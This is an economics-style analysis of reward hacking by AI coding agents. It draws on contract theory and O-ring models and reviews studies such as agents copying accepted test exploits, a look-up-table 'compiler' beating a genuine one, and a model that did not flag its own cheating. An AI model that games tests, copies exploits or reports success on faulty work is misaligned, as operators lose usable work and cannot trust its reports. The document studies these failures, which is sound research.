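Holmstrom and Milgrom apply this to a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can measure whether the work finishes on time, but not courtesy or attention to detail. If the job is worthless without the unmeasured part, they prove that the best contract of this form pays a fixed wage with no bonus. In the ten-hour example, a contractor on a fixed wage works ten hours, splits them evenly on request and delivers a value of 5. A bonus for tested features might lead the same contractor to work twelve hours, but he would spend them all on features and the value would be zero. If the value were a + b, the bonus would instead raise it from 10 to 12, before subtracting the cost of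 the bonus.

The result is this stark because any hour spent on one task is taken from the other. In a more general version of the model, work on one task can make the other easier. If teaching basic skills also makes it easier to teach higher-order thinking, the case for rewarding test scores is stronger. A firm that wants to reward its agent for passing tests would therefore want to know whether work on tested features makes integration easier or takes effort away from it.

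The AI counterpart to a weaker bonus is to optimise less strongly against the score. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) describes several earlier works that propose limiting optimisation power to reduce the risk from misspecified objectives. But the analogy is incomplete, because the fixed wage works only when the contractor is already willing to work ten hours and follow instructions about how to use them. A model's tendency to follow the untested parts of a specification has to come from its earlier training, and if that tendency is weak, training less against the tests won't strengthen it.

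Another remedy Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest is to put the easily measured tasks into one job and the rest into another, and attach strong incentives only to the first. The firm could have one agent write features and another integrate them, with a person reviewing the second agent's work. This would help only if integration can wait until the features exist, which is doubtful when the features share no data. They also suggest restricting the activities that compete for a worker's attention, which for the firm might mean requiring every feature to use a single shared data store.

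### When does every omission become costly?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines when optimising an incomplete proxy leaves people worse off than they were at the start. It describes the world as a list of attributes and assumes that the operator wants more of each. The proxy depends on only some of these attributes, and the system can't increase them all indefinitely because they draw on the same limited resources.

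Their example is a system that recommends content. The operator cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the value is the sum of the four. Resources are limited, so the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The proxy counts only revenue and engagement quality.

To put numbers on this, suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 each, and diversity and well-being at 7 each. The value is then 16. Let the system raise the first two equally and lower the other two equally, always using the full budget:

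| Revenue and engagement, each | Diversity and well-being, each | Proxy | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 7.0 | 2.0 | 16.0 |
| 5.0 | 5.0 | 10.0 | 20.0 |
| 7.07 | 0.0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation raises the value until the four attributes are equal, then lowers it. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured can therefore also occur when the proxy contains no errors about individual outputs. At the end of this path, the proxy equals the value, so the overstatement is zero, but the value to the operator is 1.9 lower than at the start and 5.9 lower than at its peak.

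Value falls here even though it is a simple sum of the attributes, because each additional unit of an attribute uses more of the budget than the last. Raising revenue from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units in the budget, while raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

Their main theorem concerns the set of states that are both achievable and worth at least some amount u. Suppose this set is compact for every u, which roughly means that going too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worth less than u. Then complete optimisation of any proxy that omits an attribute eventually pushes value down to any given level or below, provided the omitted attribute can fall far enough. If the set isn't compact for some u, at least one incomplete proxy can be optimised in a way that avoids this outcome.

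Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give three conditions that together are enough for the theorem to apply. Value and resource use are each a sum of terms, one for each attribute. Every extra unit of an attribute uses at least a fixed minimum of resources. As an attribute grows, the value gained per unit of resources, which they call sensitivity, never rises and shrinks towards zero. The a + b example fails the last condition because an hour is worth the same however many hours have already gone into that task.

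The assumption about how far an attribute can fall matters a lot in practice. Hours can't go below zero, so the worst database in the earlier example is worth nothing. The firm could lose more than the program's whole value only if the program did damage, such as by corrupting customer records. The theorem also applies to the limit of optimisation and doesn't show how much it takes to get there. In the recommender example, a developer who stopped early enough would have a net gain.

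Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies, both of which require the operator to know about the attributes the proxy omits. If the system could hold every omitted attribute constant, any gain in the proxy would be a gain in value. They concede that this is hard when the omitted attributes are numerous and unknown. The operator could instead keep changing the proxy so that it always rewards the attributes to which value is most sensitive. In the recommender example, that means rewarding revenue and engagement until all four attributes reach 5, then stopping.

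They prove that this approach improves matters if the system changes the world slowly relative to the operator's updates, and if it sacrifices omitted attributes only when doing so improves its score on the proxy. Without the second condition, the only way to guarantee no loss is to switch the system off immediately. The operator must also be able to see the current state of the omitted attributes, because a firm that never tests integration, for example, can't tell when integration has become the more urgent need.

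### Wang and Huang's distortion index

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, adapt Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory to AI systems and try to predict which qualities will suffer before anyone deploys the system. A task has N qualities, of which the evaluation scores K. Quality i has a true weight w_i for the operator and, if scored, a reward weight r_i. A number λ between 0 and 1 describes how far the evaluation, as opposed to the operator's real priorities, drives the system's behaviour. The distortion index is

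D_i = λ × r_i/w_i + (1 − λ) for a scored quality

D_i = 1 − λ for an unscored quality.

The system divides a fixed amount of effort among the qualities as if each had weight D_i × w_i, and effort on each has diminishing returns.

Suppose two qualities each have a true weight of 1, and each is worth the square root of the hours spent on it. The evaluation scores only one of them, with a reward weight of 3, and λ is 0.5. The index is then 2 for the scored quality and 0.5 for the other, so they get 9.4 hours and 0.6 hours. The total value is 3.84, which is 14% less than the 4.47 an even split would give. If the same hours went into the database worth √(a × b), the loss would be 53%. The index describes where effort goes, but an operator needs separate knowledge of the task to work out how much value the shift loses.

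Wang and Huang prove that, in their model, unscored qualities never get more effort than they would under the best allocation, and that total value is lower than it could be. Their further claim that a scored quality gets too much effort whenever its index is above 1, assuming the same returns to effort on every quality, is wrong. Suppose three equally important qualities have indices of 3, 1.1 and 0.5. With square-root returns, the system splits ten hours of effort into 8.6, 1.2 and 0.2. The best allocation gives each quality 3.3 hours, so the second gets far too little even though its index is above 1. When qualities are equally important and have the same returns to effort, the index correctly ranks them by the effort they will receive, but an operator can't tell from one quality's index whether it will get too much effort or too little.

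### Does coverage fall toward zero as an agent gains tools?

Wang and Huang's most striking claim concerns agents that use tools, such as a search engine, a code interpreter or a payment system. Each tool adds at least one quality to check, namely whether the agent uses it properly. Pairs of tools add more, because the agent may pass the output of one to another wrongly. With T tools, they assume that the number of qualities is at least

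N(T) = T + α × T(T − 1)/2,

where α is the fraction of pairs that interact in a way that matters.

If every pair of tools interacts, 10 tools give 55 qualities and 100 tools give 5,050. An operator with a budget for five checks per tool covers 91% of the qualities with 10 tools but only 10% with 100. Coverage keeps falling toward zero as tools are added, unless spending on evaluation grows with the square of the number of tools. Wang and Huang conclude that reward hacking gets worse without limit, and say that their axioms should be undeniable to anyone working on alignment.

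The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on α staying constant as tools accumulate. Wang and Huang argue that α can't be zero, because combining tools that never interact would have no benefit, but it could still shrink. If each tool interacts with only five others, 100 tools give 350 qualities, and the same budget of five checks per tool could cover all of them. Software engineers often design systems to limit interactions this way.

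Counting qualities equally is also questionable. Wang and Huang accept that N depends on how an analyst divides up quality. Their first result still holds, because it requires only that the reward leave something out. But the coverage ratio K/N changes whenever someone splits one quality into two. An operator who covers 10% of the interactions may have covered nearly all the value if customers rarely use the rest.

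The paper considers the objection that one end-to-end score could judge the whole result. It replies that a single score is one-dimensional, so K = 1 however sophisticated the evaluator is. This fails as a general argument, because a single score equal to the true value would also have K = 1, and a system that maximised it would choose the best allocation. The damage comes from the score being inaccurate. Nobody has a perfectly accurate score for complex work, but a test that uses several features at once can cover several interactions between them.

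Wang and Huang cite their first result for the last step, from falling coverage to rising loss, but that result only compares the system with the best allocation. It doesn't show that the loss grows as coverage shrinks, and in their own model the loss can fall instead. The table assumes equal true weights of 1, square-root returns and λ = 0.5.

| Share of qualities scored | Value kept if each scored quality has a reward weight of 3 | Value kept if a fixed total reward weight is divided among the scored qualities |
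|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 86% | 89% |
| 20% | 80% | 71% |
| 5% | 87% | 42% |
| 1% | 96% | 20% |

In the middle column, the loss is greatest at 20% coverage and shrinks as coverage falls further, because a few scored qualities can't draw much effort away from hundreds of others. In the right-hand column, the reward on each scored quality grows as fewer qualities are scored (the total is set so that full coverage causes no distortion), and the loss keeps rising, as Wang and Huang expect. The right-hand column probably better matches the situation of a developer who trains hard on one overall score, whatever it covers. Wang and Huang's conclusion is plausible for such a developer, but it depends on an assumption about reward weights that isn't among the axioms.

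### Tests on real systems

Wang and Huang report no experiments. They suggest giving the same model progressively more tools and measuring whether the unscored qualities deteriorate. *reward-lens* (Nadaf, 2026), a software library for examining reward models, includes a modified version of the index based on how well a set of probes can distinguish good from bad on each quality. Nadaf proposes testing the index by leaving one quality out of a reward model's evaluation, computing the index, training a policy against that model and checking whether the predicted quality is the one that declines. Nadaf had not run this test, and nobody appears to have published one since.

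Some evidence supports the more basic assumption that language models adjust their effort to incentives. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) reviews experiments, including one in which models choose how much costly effort to supply under different contracts, and concludes that their behaviour responds to the contract and to what others can observe. The experiments are games with stated payoffs, though, and don't involve training on an incomplete score.

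The closest evidence from training comes from Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions. Another model graded the answers using rubrics, which are lists of criteria for a good answer. About 90% of the rubric weight rewarded including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer. Less than 9% went to checking that claims were true or that unwanted material was absent.

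Even with an accurate grader, training on the medical questions moved the answers toward what the rubrics rewarded. Three frontier models judged the answers without the rubric on a seven-point scale. They rated completeness 1.07 points higher than before training, but factual correctness 0.85 lower, relevance 1.10 lower and conciseness 2.91 lower. Overall quality was 1.02 points lower than the original model's. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions, whereas judges without it preferred the original model on 78.4%.

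The multi-task theory predicts this pattern, but Mahmoud and colleagues describe their analysis of the rubrics as correlational. They didn't vary the rubric weights to see whether the neglected qualities recovered, ran each configuration only once, and used language models as judges. Competition for the model's limited effort may not be the whole explanation. The trained model wrote much longer answers containing more claims, and more of those claims were wrong. Padding an answer to satisfy a checklist makes it less concise even when the model has effort to spare.

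## Why can one unnoticed exploit cost more than the task in which it occurs?

A program with neglected integration is worth less than its score suggests, and the loss can extend beyond that program once someone relies on its output. People and agents may build later work on it, and the operator may make decisions based on its score. An operator who knows that some outputs are faulty, but not which ones, must also check or discount all the rest.

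### Twenty parts that depend on one another

Suppose the firm's database grows into a system of twenty parts that works only if every part does. Agents write the parts, and each passes its own tests, but 2% of parts contain a fault that those tests miss. If faults occur independently, the probability that all twenty parts are sound is 0.98^20 = 0.668, so the system has a 33% chance of being faulty.

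If a $1,000 system has twenty parts, each with an independent 2% chance of a fault, and any fault makes the whole system worthless, the average loss is $332. A firm that valued each part at $50 and expected to lose 2% of that would predict a total loss of $20. The average loss is nearly 17 times as large because a fault in one part also destroys the value of the other nineteen.

Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, built an economic model of production that works this way. The name comes from the seals whose malfunction destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with n tasks is

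E(y) = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ × nB,

where nB is the output when nobody makes a mistake, and each q is the share of the product's value that survives one task on average. A q of 0.98 can mean a 2% chance of ruining the product or a certain loss of 2% of its value. Either way, twenty such tasks leave an average of $668 out of $1,000. The certain losses might be harder to notice, because no system would ever fail outright.

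Kremer's model helps explain how small differences in workers' skill could produce large differences in output between countries. Raising skill (q) from 0.98 to 0.99 in each of twenty tasks raises the product's expected value by 22%, from $668 to $818. Mistakes also reduce value more when a product needs more tasks. If each part has a 2% chance of being faulty, 10% of five-part systems would be faulty, compared with 87% of hundred-part systems.

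The 33% figure holds only if different workers' mistakes are independent, which is doubtful for twenty copies of one model working against similar tests. With a 2% fault rate, the share of faulty systems could range from 2%, if all the faults fell in the same few systems, to 40%, if no two fell in the same system. The 33% figure is therefore near the worst case.

The arithmetic also doesn't apply to independent tasks. If the twenty parts were separate programs for different customers, one fault would spoil only one program, and the average loss would be the $20 the firm predicted. Much real software falls between these two cases, since a fault in a rarely used report does little harm to the rest of the system.

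### Faults that surface early

Work that depends on earlier steps can still be safe if faults become visible before anyone builds on them. Kremer gives the example of Rembrandt's workshop, where one assistant prepared the canvas and another painted most of a figure. Rembrandt added the face and hands only if the figure was acceptable.

The table shows how many parts the firm's agents would have to build, on average, to get one sound twenty-part system.

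| When a fault shows | What the agents must redo | Parts built per sound system |
|---|---|---|
| As soon as the part is finished | That part | 20.4 |
| As soon as the part is finished | That part and everything before it | 24.9 |
| When someone tests the finished system | Everything | 30.0 |

If no one ever notices the fault, the agents build only twenty parts, but a third of the systems the firm deploys are faulty.

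In the middle row, a late mistake does the most damage because it destroys the most finished work. Kremer concludes that the most skilled workers will end up in the later stages of such a process. But hiding a fault wastes the most extra work when the fault comes early. A fault in the second of twenty parts wastes two parts' work if someone notices it at once and all twenty parts' work if nobody does, whereas a fault in the last part wastes all twenty either way.

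Ordinary checks miss subtle exploits, and firms have a reason to make fewer checks as AI improves. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) models work in which AI carries out several steps in a row and a person checks only the last output. In the paper's example, AI finds data, analyses it and drafts a report, which a data scientist then reviews. Adding a step to the chain makes success less likely but doesn't raise the cost of checking.

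Suppose an agent builds a system of 20 parts at $10 each, 2% of the parts are faulty, and a person charges $40 to check either one part or the finished system. Checking every part and redoing the faulty ones costs about $1,020 per sound system. Checking only the finished system, and starting again if it fails, costs about $360. A firm would sensibly choose the single check, but the saving depends on that check catching the faults. If an exploit can pass it, the firm no longer has the 19 other checks in which someone might have noticed the problem.

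### Exploits that other agents copy

Agents also build on earlier work by imitating it. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments from Harvard Business School on whether coding agents copy each other's exploits. Most of the coding problems included one faulty test that every correct program would fail. The instructions forbade agents to write code for particular test inputs and told them to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. An agent counted as cheating if it broke the rule to pass the faulty test.

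OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. Vaid then put agents running this model into teams of 4 or 16 for three rounds. Each agent could see the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the automatic check had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Those two figures may overstate the effect of seeing a cheat. An agent in a live team saw one only if a teammate had already cheated, and some problems may have invited cheating more than others. In a later experiment, Vaid controlled the number of accepted cheats in the record:

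| Model | Agents that cheated with no accepted cheat in view | Agents that cheated with one in view |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5.6-luna | 44% | 96% |
| gpt-4.1 | 9% | 86% |
| gpt-5.6-terra | 17% | 58% |

The effect is still large, but it varies by model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat.

In the first round of the team experiment, 33% of agents cheated even though the shared record was empty and they had nothing to copy. Vaid traced this mainly to one sentence in the instructions, which stated that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Single agents that read this sentence cheated in 30 of 68 cases, while team agents with an empty record and no such sentence cheated in 4 of 68.

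Catching a cheat did not reliably stop it from spreading. An AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Warnings from honest agents worked much better before acceptance. After a warning, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, compared with 82% if the check had already accepted it. An operator who finds an exploit after accepting it may therefore have to find its copies too.

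Cheating carried over to new problems less consistently. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat were more likely to cheat on a second problem in the same conversation (70%, compared with 32% for those that had not). But when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the corresponding rates were 39% and 32%. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the code of six neighbours, one planted cheater led to 30% of agents cheating by the fourth round after the cheat appeared. When these networks moved on to a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

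This single-author preprint measures how often agents broke a rule, not how much value anyone lost. Honest code also could not pass the tests, which made cheating unusually attractive. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, researchers trained small models to exploit a test system, then gave their passing programs to other models as examples for new tasks. Honest code could pass most of these new tasks at least sometimes. With ten examples from one of the trained models, Claude Opus 4.7 produced an exploit in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%.

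The researchers also passed code along chains, with each agent learning from the passing programs of the one before. Let x be the share of exploits among those programs, and suppose each agent sees k of them. When x is small, the chance that an agent sees an exploit is about kx. If it then copies the exploit with probability θ, it produces a new one with probability kxθ. Without an exploit in view, it writes a passing program with probability u. The share of exploits among passing programs therefore changes at each step by a factor of roughly

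R = kθ/u.

Exploits spread if R is above 1 and die out if it is below 1. Suppose agents see five examples and, when exactly one is an exploit, copy it 10% of the time. R is then 0.56 if they can solve 90% of tasks honestly and 1.67 if they can solve only 30%. The formula assumes that agents never invent an exploit themselves. Vaid's results contradict this for at least one AI model, so some exploits could remain even when R is below 1.

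The experiments fit this pattern. Across the full set of tasks, honest programs generally diluted the exploits as the chain went on. On tasks that a model solved at most half the time, exploits persisted in several chains after the original source had left, and in one they became more common. The comments justifying them also became more frequent and more persuasive.

When agents copy earlier work, an exploit in one task can spread to others, which doesn't happen when the tasks are independent. Twenty separate programs with a 2% fault rate contain 0.4 faults on average. If agents instead write the programs in sequence, each reading all the earlier ones, and the fault rate jumps to 94% after the first exploit, the average rises to 3.5. This is an extreme case, because the 94% figure comes from a setting where honest code could not pass. In the twenty-part system, where a single fault spoils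 the whole, copying would not change the share of faulty systems, but it would leave more parts to repair.

### Decisions based on an inflated score

In the Redwood Research post, published in April 2026, Ryan Greenblatt described an exploit that wasted effort outside the run that produced it. He had several AI runs try approaches in parallel to a task whose aim was to raise a number. He then had a model merge the approaches and describe how they differed. One approach seemed to perform much better than it did because it was cheating, and the model did not clearly flag this. Greenblatt wasted time having the model merge the approaches and tune the result.

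When Greenblatt asked the model whether it had cheated, it immediately confirmed that it had. A careful reader could also have worked this out from its earlier summary, but the summary gave him little reason to suspect it. Greenblatt doesn't say how much time he lost, so his account illustrates the mechanism but not the size of the loss.

How much an exploit costs depends on whether it changes a decision. Suppose the firm tries out two agents on one program each and will give the better one its next hundred programs. The first agent's program is worth $800 and scores $800. The second agent's is worth $700, but an exploit inflates its score. If the exploit adds $90, the first agent still wins and the decision costs nothing. If it adds $110, only $20 more, the second agent wins. The firm then loses $100 on each of the next hundred programs, or $10,000 in total, assuming the trial was typical.

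AI systems that assign work can make the same mistake. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* gave an orchestrator (a model that chooses which agent does each task) four coding agents, one of which exploited the tests. The orchestrator could see each agent's earlier programs and its record of passes. Several orchestrators chose the exploiting agent more often than they chose an honest version of it under the same name, even when the researchers withheld the agents' size and running cost. If agents share their code, giving more tasks to an exploiting agent also gives the others more exploits to copy.

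In another test, a model combined four agents' programs into a final one. The final program often kept an exploit if no honest agent had passed, but almost never if one had. Operators are therefore least protected on their hardest tasks, where an honest program is least likely to pass.

Automation decisions can go wrong for the same reason. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, extends Kremer's model, in which the qualities of all tasks are multiplied together, to machines that replace people in some tasks. Suppose a person does one task at a quality of 0.95, and an agent scores 0.99 in tests when its true quality is 0.90. Replacing the person appears to raise the value of the whole product by 4% but lowers it by 5%, reducing the value of even the work that people still do well. In the model, people also have more time for their remaining tasks, and doing those better might make up for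 the loss.

### Checking or discounting everything else

Now suppose agents complete 100 separate tasks for the firm. Each result is worth $100 if it is sound, but five have hidden faults, and the firm doesn't know which five. It can run a perfect check for $40 a task and discard whatever fails.

| Cost of using one faulty task | Value if the firm checks nothing | Value if the firm checks everything |
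|---|---|---|
| $400 | $7,500 | $5,500 |
| $1,500 | $2,000 | $5,500 |

The 95 sound tasks are worth $9,500 in every case. The firm loses part of that to the cost of the five faults or, if it checks the work, to the $4,000 cost of checking. If the agents had flagged the five faulty tasks, the firm could have discarded them and kept the full $9,500.

The work appears to be worth $10,000, but if a fault costs $1,500, the firm's best option in the table yields $5,500. Exploits in 5% of the tasks therefore reduce the apparent value by 45%. Only $500 of the missing $4,500 is value that the five tasks failed to deliver. The other $4,000 is the cost of checking, which the firm would avoid if the agents flagged their own faults.

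Checking every task saves money when the fault rate times the cost of a fault exceeds the cost of a check. In this example, that happens once a fault costs more than $800. Above $800, the firm's loss no longer grows with the cost of a fault, because the firm checks every task and never uses faulty work.

Reducing the number of exploits may help surprisingly little at first. If a fault costs $1,500, the firm would have these options:

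| Faulty tasks out of 100 | Check nothing | Check everything | Better option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | $2,000 | $5,500 | $5,500 |
| 3 | $5,200 | $5,700 | $5,700 |
| 2 | $6,800 | $5,800 | $6,800 |
| 1 | $8,400 | $5,900 | $8,400 |

Reducing the faults from five to three gains the firm only $200 because it still has to check everything, while reducing them from three to one gains $2,700 because it can stop checking. To decide whether to stop, the firm would need to estimate the fault rate, perhaps by auditing a sample.

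The exploits don't account for the whole checking bill if the firm would have checked the work anyway. Suppose five other tasks contain honest mistakes that only the $40 check can find. The firm would then spend $4,000 on checks even if no agent exploited a test, and the five exploits would cost it only another $500. The 45% figure therefore applies only to work that the firm could have left unchecked if there were no exploits.

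A firm that can't tell which tasks are faulty has to value every task at the average. If a fault costs $1,500, that average is 0.95 × $100 − 0.05 × $1,500 = $20, even though 95 of the 100 tasks are worth $100 each. If a fault costs more than $1,900, the average is negative, and the firm should refuse all the work, including the sound tasks. Akerlof (1970) analysed a similar problem with used cars in *The Market for "Lemons"*. Buyers who can't tell good cars from bad will pay only for average quality, so owners of good cars may refuse to sell. An AI agent doesn't withdraw its good work, but the operator may stop using agents for tasks in which a hidden fault would be expensive.

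Streb and Torrens (2012) add in *Honesty, lemons, and symbolic signals* that dishonesty turns language into cheap talk, meaning statements a speaker loses nothing by making. If an agent reports success whether its work is sound or faulty, the report doesn't help the firm decide what to check.

Even incomplete honesty would be valuable. Suppose the agents flag four of the five faulty tasks and also wrongly flag ten sound ones. The firm can check the fourteen flagged tasks for $560 and use the rest unchecked. After paying $1,500 for the one remaining fault, it is left with $7,440, which is $1,940 more than if it had checked everything.

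Real checks also make mistakes. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* used AI verifiers to accept or reject programs. The verifiers blocked most exploits, but even those verifiers that let almost no exploits through rejected some genuine solutions. Most verifiers also let more exploits through when they could see that a program had passed the original tests. In the firm's example, a check that caught every fault but wrongly rejected a tenth of the sound tasks would reduce the value from $5,500 to $4,550.

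## How much value has been lost in software work?

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of how much money or how many working hours people who use coding agents lose to reward hacking. Researchers have mostly measured how much an agent's test score overstates the quality of its program, by comparing the score with a stricter judgement of the same program. A few of their results also show what the operator could have had instead, which lets us calculate a loss.

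### Thirty programs with hidden tests

Zhao and colleagues at the company Weco AI published SpecBench, a set of thirty tasks, in May 2026. Their reference versions range from about 1,500 lines for a parser for a common data format to about 110,000 lines for an operating-system kernel. A task has on average 59 visible tests and 93 held-out ones. The reference versions pass all of them, so every task can be solved.

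The researchers ran three coding agents about 2,000 times in total: Codex with a GPT-5.2 model, Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenCode with several other models. In each run, an outer program repeatedly asked the agent for improvements, ran the visible tests and selected which version to continue from. The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their pass rates on held-out tests varied widely. Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the held-out tests than on the visible ones with each of the outer program's three search methods.

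Larger programs had larger gaps. Zhao and colleagues fitted a line to the 90th-percentile gap, which only one run in ten exceeds, and found that it grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the length of the reference version. At that rate, doubling the length adds about 8 points. They report a worst-case gap of 21 points for tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points for tasks over 25,000.

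Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation in the gap (R² = 0.21), so a firm couldn't use the fitted line to predict the gap in its own program. Only eight tasks are longer than 25,000 lines, and most of those are compilers, databases and similar systems whose parts depend heavily on each other. Length and interdependence therefore rise together, and Zhao and colleagues suspect that interdependence is the real cause.

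Stronger models, as ranked by their scores on the general-knowledge exam MMLU, had smaller gaps between visible and held-out pass rates, though even the strongest had some. Visible pass rates hardly differed between strong and weak models, so an operator who switched to a cheaper model would see almost no change in the test report. The operator's loss would be the drop in the held-out pass rate, which could be large.

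Apart from such comparisons between models, SpecBench measures overstatement, so a small gap doesn't guarantee a good program. On the C compiler task, some of the agents' compilers had a gap of zero because they didn't work at all.

### How much of the gap is gaming?

Zhao and colleagues count any gap as reward hacking, but one of their experiments casts doubt on this. They expanded the visible set with tests that combine features. These tests had two levels of difficulty, and the harder ones were about as difficult as the held-out set.

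On the SQL database, the gap fell from 35 points to 9, though the database has only 11 held-out tests, so the improvement is equivalent to about three of them. That agent could apparently integrate the features once it had a reason to. On the C compiler, the gap grew by 25 points. On several other tasks it barely changed, which the researchers take as a sign that the combinations were "genuinely difficult to implement". That explanation is hard to reconcile with their claim that every gap is reward hacking.

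When they inspected the programs, they also found that deliberate exploits were rare, and that far more programs had features that worked only in isolation or failed in unusual cases. They write that the agent was not deliberately reward hacking when it produced the database features that worked only in isolation, although reward hacking doesn't require intent.

Honest work can also score somewhat lower on fresh tests. In *BAITBENCH*, most runs scored at least slightly lower on held-out data, including runs the judges had cleared of hacking, but the hacked runs had much larger gaps. The judges had seen the held-out scores when they decided which runs were hacked, so this difference isn't independent evidence that a large gap indicates hacking.

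Zhao and colleagues also tested a compiler that nobody had optimised against SpecBench's tests. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote its 186,000 lines under continuous human supervision, and its developers checked it against more than 900 C programs commonly used to test compilers. It passed 97.8% of SpecBench's visible tests and 83.3% of the held-out ones. Almost all of the difference came from tests that contained invalid programs, such as one that declares the same variable twice. The compiler accepted these programs when it should have rejected them, because the suite used in its development contained only valid programs.

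The reward left out this quality, and the value lost depends on who uses the compiler. Someone who compiles finished, correct code loses almost nothing, while a programmer who relies on the compiler to catch mistakes loses much of the reason for having one. The 14.5-point gap doesn't reflect this difference, because it is the same for both users.

### A working compiler thrown away

The memorised "compiler" is the clearest case of actual loss in SpecBench. Codex ran the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table. Its own program, which had no code for compiling, computed a short identifier from its input, looked it up in the table and produced instructions that printed the saved answer.

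Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a genuine 7,900-line compiler. The outer program discarded it because the table scored higher on the visible tests.

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Overstatement (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine compiler | 53% | 43% | 10 |
| Look-up table | 97% | 0% | 97 |

The table's score overstates its value by 97 points. The loss compared with keeping the genuine compiler is 43 points. A compiler that fails most of its tests isn't ready to use either, but an agent or a programmer could keep improving it, unlike the table. Zhao and colleagues chose this run from about 2,000 because it was extreme.

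An earlier version of their work, included as an appendix, comes closer to measuring losses routinely. Agents had to speed up 43 GPU kernels, the small programs that carry out the basic calculations in a neural network. Their score was each kernel's speed when run alone. The researchers then put the kernel into a full model and timed its training. In 73.8% of cases, the kernel ran faster alone, but training was no faster or failed. On ten algorithm design problems, 46.8% of the results improved the visible score but not the hidden one.

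Compared with keeping the original code, the operator gained nothing in those cases and may have ended up worse off, and also paid for the search. But the percentages combine kernels that left training speed unchanged with kernels that slowed or broke training. They may also include honest improvements that were too small to detect. If a kernel takes up 1% of training time, doubling its speed shortens training by only 0.5%, which ordinary variation in timing could hide.

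The share of kernel tasks with an apparent improvement exceeded the share with a real one by 26.4 percentage points after 10 search steps and by 57.8 after 100. Having the model review its own history for signs of hacking helped only sometimes. Two versions of this review reduced the hacking rate on kernels from 78.5% to about 60%, but two others did not reduce it. On the algorithm problems, one version raised the rate from 44.1% to 64.8%.

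### What maintainers would accept

People judge code by standards that no test covers, not even a held-out one. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 problems from open-source Python projects. An agent writes a patch (a change to the code) for each problem, and an automated grader runs tests to check whether it works. In a real project, the patch would go to a maintainer, who helps decide which changes to adopt.

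METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, compared the two kinds of judgement in March 2026. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 patches by five AI models, along with 47 patches that people had written and the projects had adopted. METR didn't tell them which patches were which. The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, so their decisions involve a good deal of taste or chance. METR corrected for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 0.68, so a raw rate of 34% becomes an adjusted rate of 50%.

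After the correction, the grader's pass rate was on average 24.2 percentage points higher than the maintainers' acceptance rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed the grader. Without the correction, the gap was 34.9 points.

The correction is less certain than the standard error suggests, because METR didn't include the uncertainty in the 68%. With only 47 patches, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 55% to 81%. METR's two gaps imply that about 58% of the models' attempts passed the grader and that, before the correction, about 23% satisfied the maintainers. Using those averages, the adjusted gap would be about 30 points if the true rate were 81% and about 16 points, which is still substantial, if it were 55%.

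The maintainers rejected patches mainly for failing to fix the problem, breaking other code, or being poorly written (for example, too long or inconsistent with the project's conventions). The mix of reasons varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the grader far more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more patches that passed the grader without fixing the problem. Claude 4 Opus had more patches whose only fault was poor code, and Claude 4.5 Sonnet mostly improved on that. GPT-5 wrote noticeably poorer code than the later Anthropic models.

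The gap would exaggerate the problem if most rejections were over small matters of style. A maintainer might tidy up awkward code in minutes, whereas a patch that breaks something else can do more harm than good. METR partly tested this by counting a patch as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being acceptable. About 85% of the human patches met a similar standard. The models' scores were still only about half of those from the grader, so minor objections can't explain most of the gap.

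METR cautions that each agent had one attempt and no chance to respond to the review, whereas a human developer would normally revise the patch. METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the faults and does not claim that the models had reached the limit of their ability. The maintainers worked without their usual automated checks, and they may have recognised some of the human patches, which would make the gap look too large. However, METR asked them to overlook missing tests, which favoured the models.

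The newest model in the study was Claude 4.5 Sonnet, from September 2025, so the figures don't describe current agents. The trend is too uncertain to help much in updating the figures. Maintainers' acceptance rate rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than the grader's pass rate, with a standard error of 5.5. Among only the models that held the record when they were released, the difference was 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1.

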